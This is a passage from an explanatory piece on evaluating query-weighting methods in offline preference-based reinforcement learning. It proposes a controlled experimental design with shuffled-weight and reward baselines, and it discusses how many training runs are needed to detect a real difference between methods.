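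Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts to press a button behind a wall, compared with 0.3% for the two-step method. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded in 27% of attempts and the two-step method in 87%. A weighting method tested on only one of these tasks could look very good or very bad for reasons unrelated to the weights.

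### A fair test of the weights

A fair test would change only the query weights. Every version would use the same log, labelled queries, answers, dynamics model, offline algorithm and degree of pessimism. Each would also refit the reward equally often and restart from the same policy, because extra training can improve a policy by itself.

Equal weights are the obvious control, but shuffling the weights randomly among the queries would be just as informative. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the weights, and so the effective sample size, but removes any connection with the counterfactual trajectories. If the real weights do no better than the shuffled ones, any improvement over equal weights does not come from their relevance to the policy.

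The test should also include policies trained on the true reward, zero reward and reversed reward to confirm that the reward matters on the chosen tasks. Li and colleagues recommend this for offline learning in general. It would help to vary the number of labels in the unweighted version, because weights can't improve the policy on a task where ten labels already work as well as the true reward.

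A simulation can test whether weighting helps because the reward model is misspecified. It would compare a reward model that receives all the inputs that determine the true reward with one missing an input, such as the water on the kettle's handle. With enough labels, weighting should help only the model with the missing input, and only if the new policy stays near the trajectories used to set the weights. If weighting helped the complete model just as much, the misspecification explanation would be wrong.

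Such a test needs more training runs than most papers report. In Kang and Oh's results, the standard deviation between runs of APPO is 10 points or more in over half the cases. With a standard deviation of 10 points, an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference requires about 63 independent runs of each version. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, which is larger than the effect.
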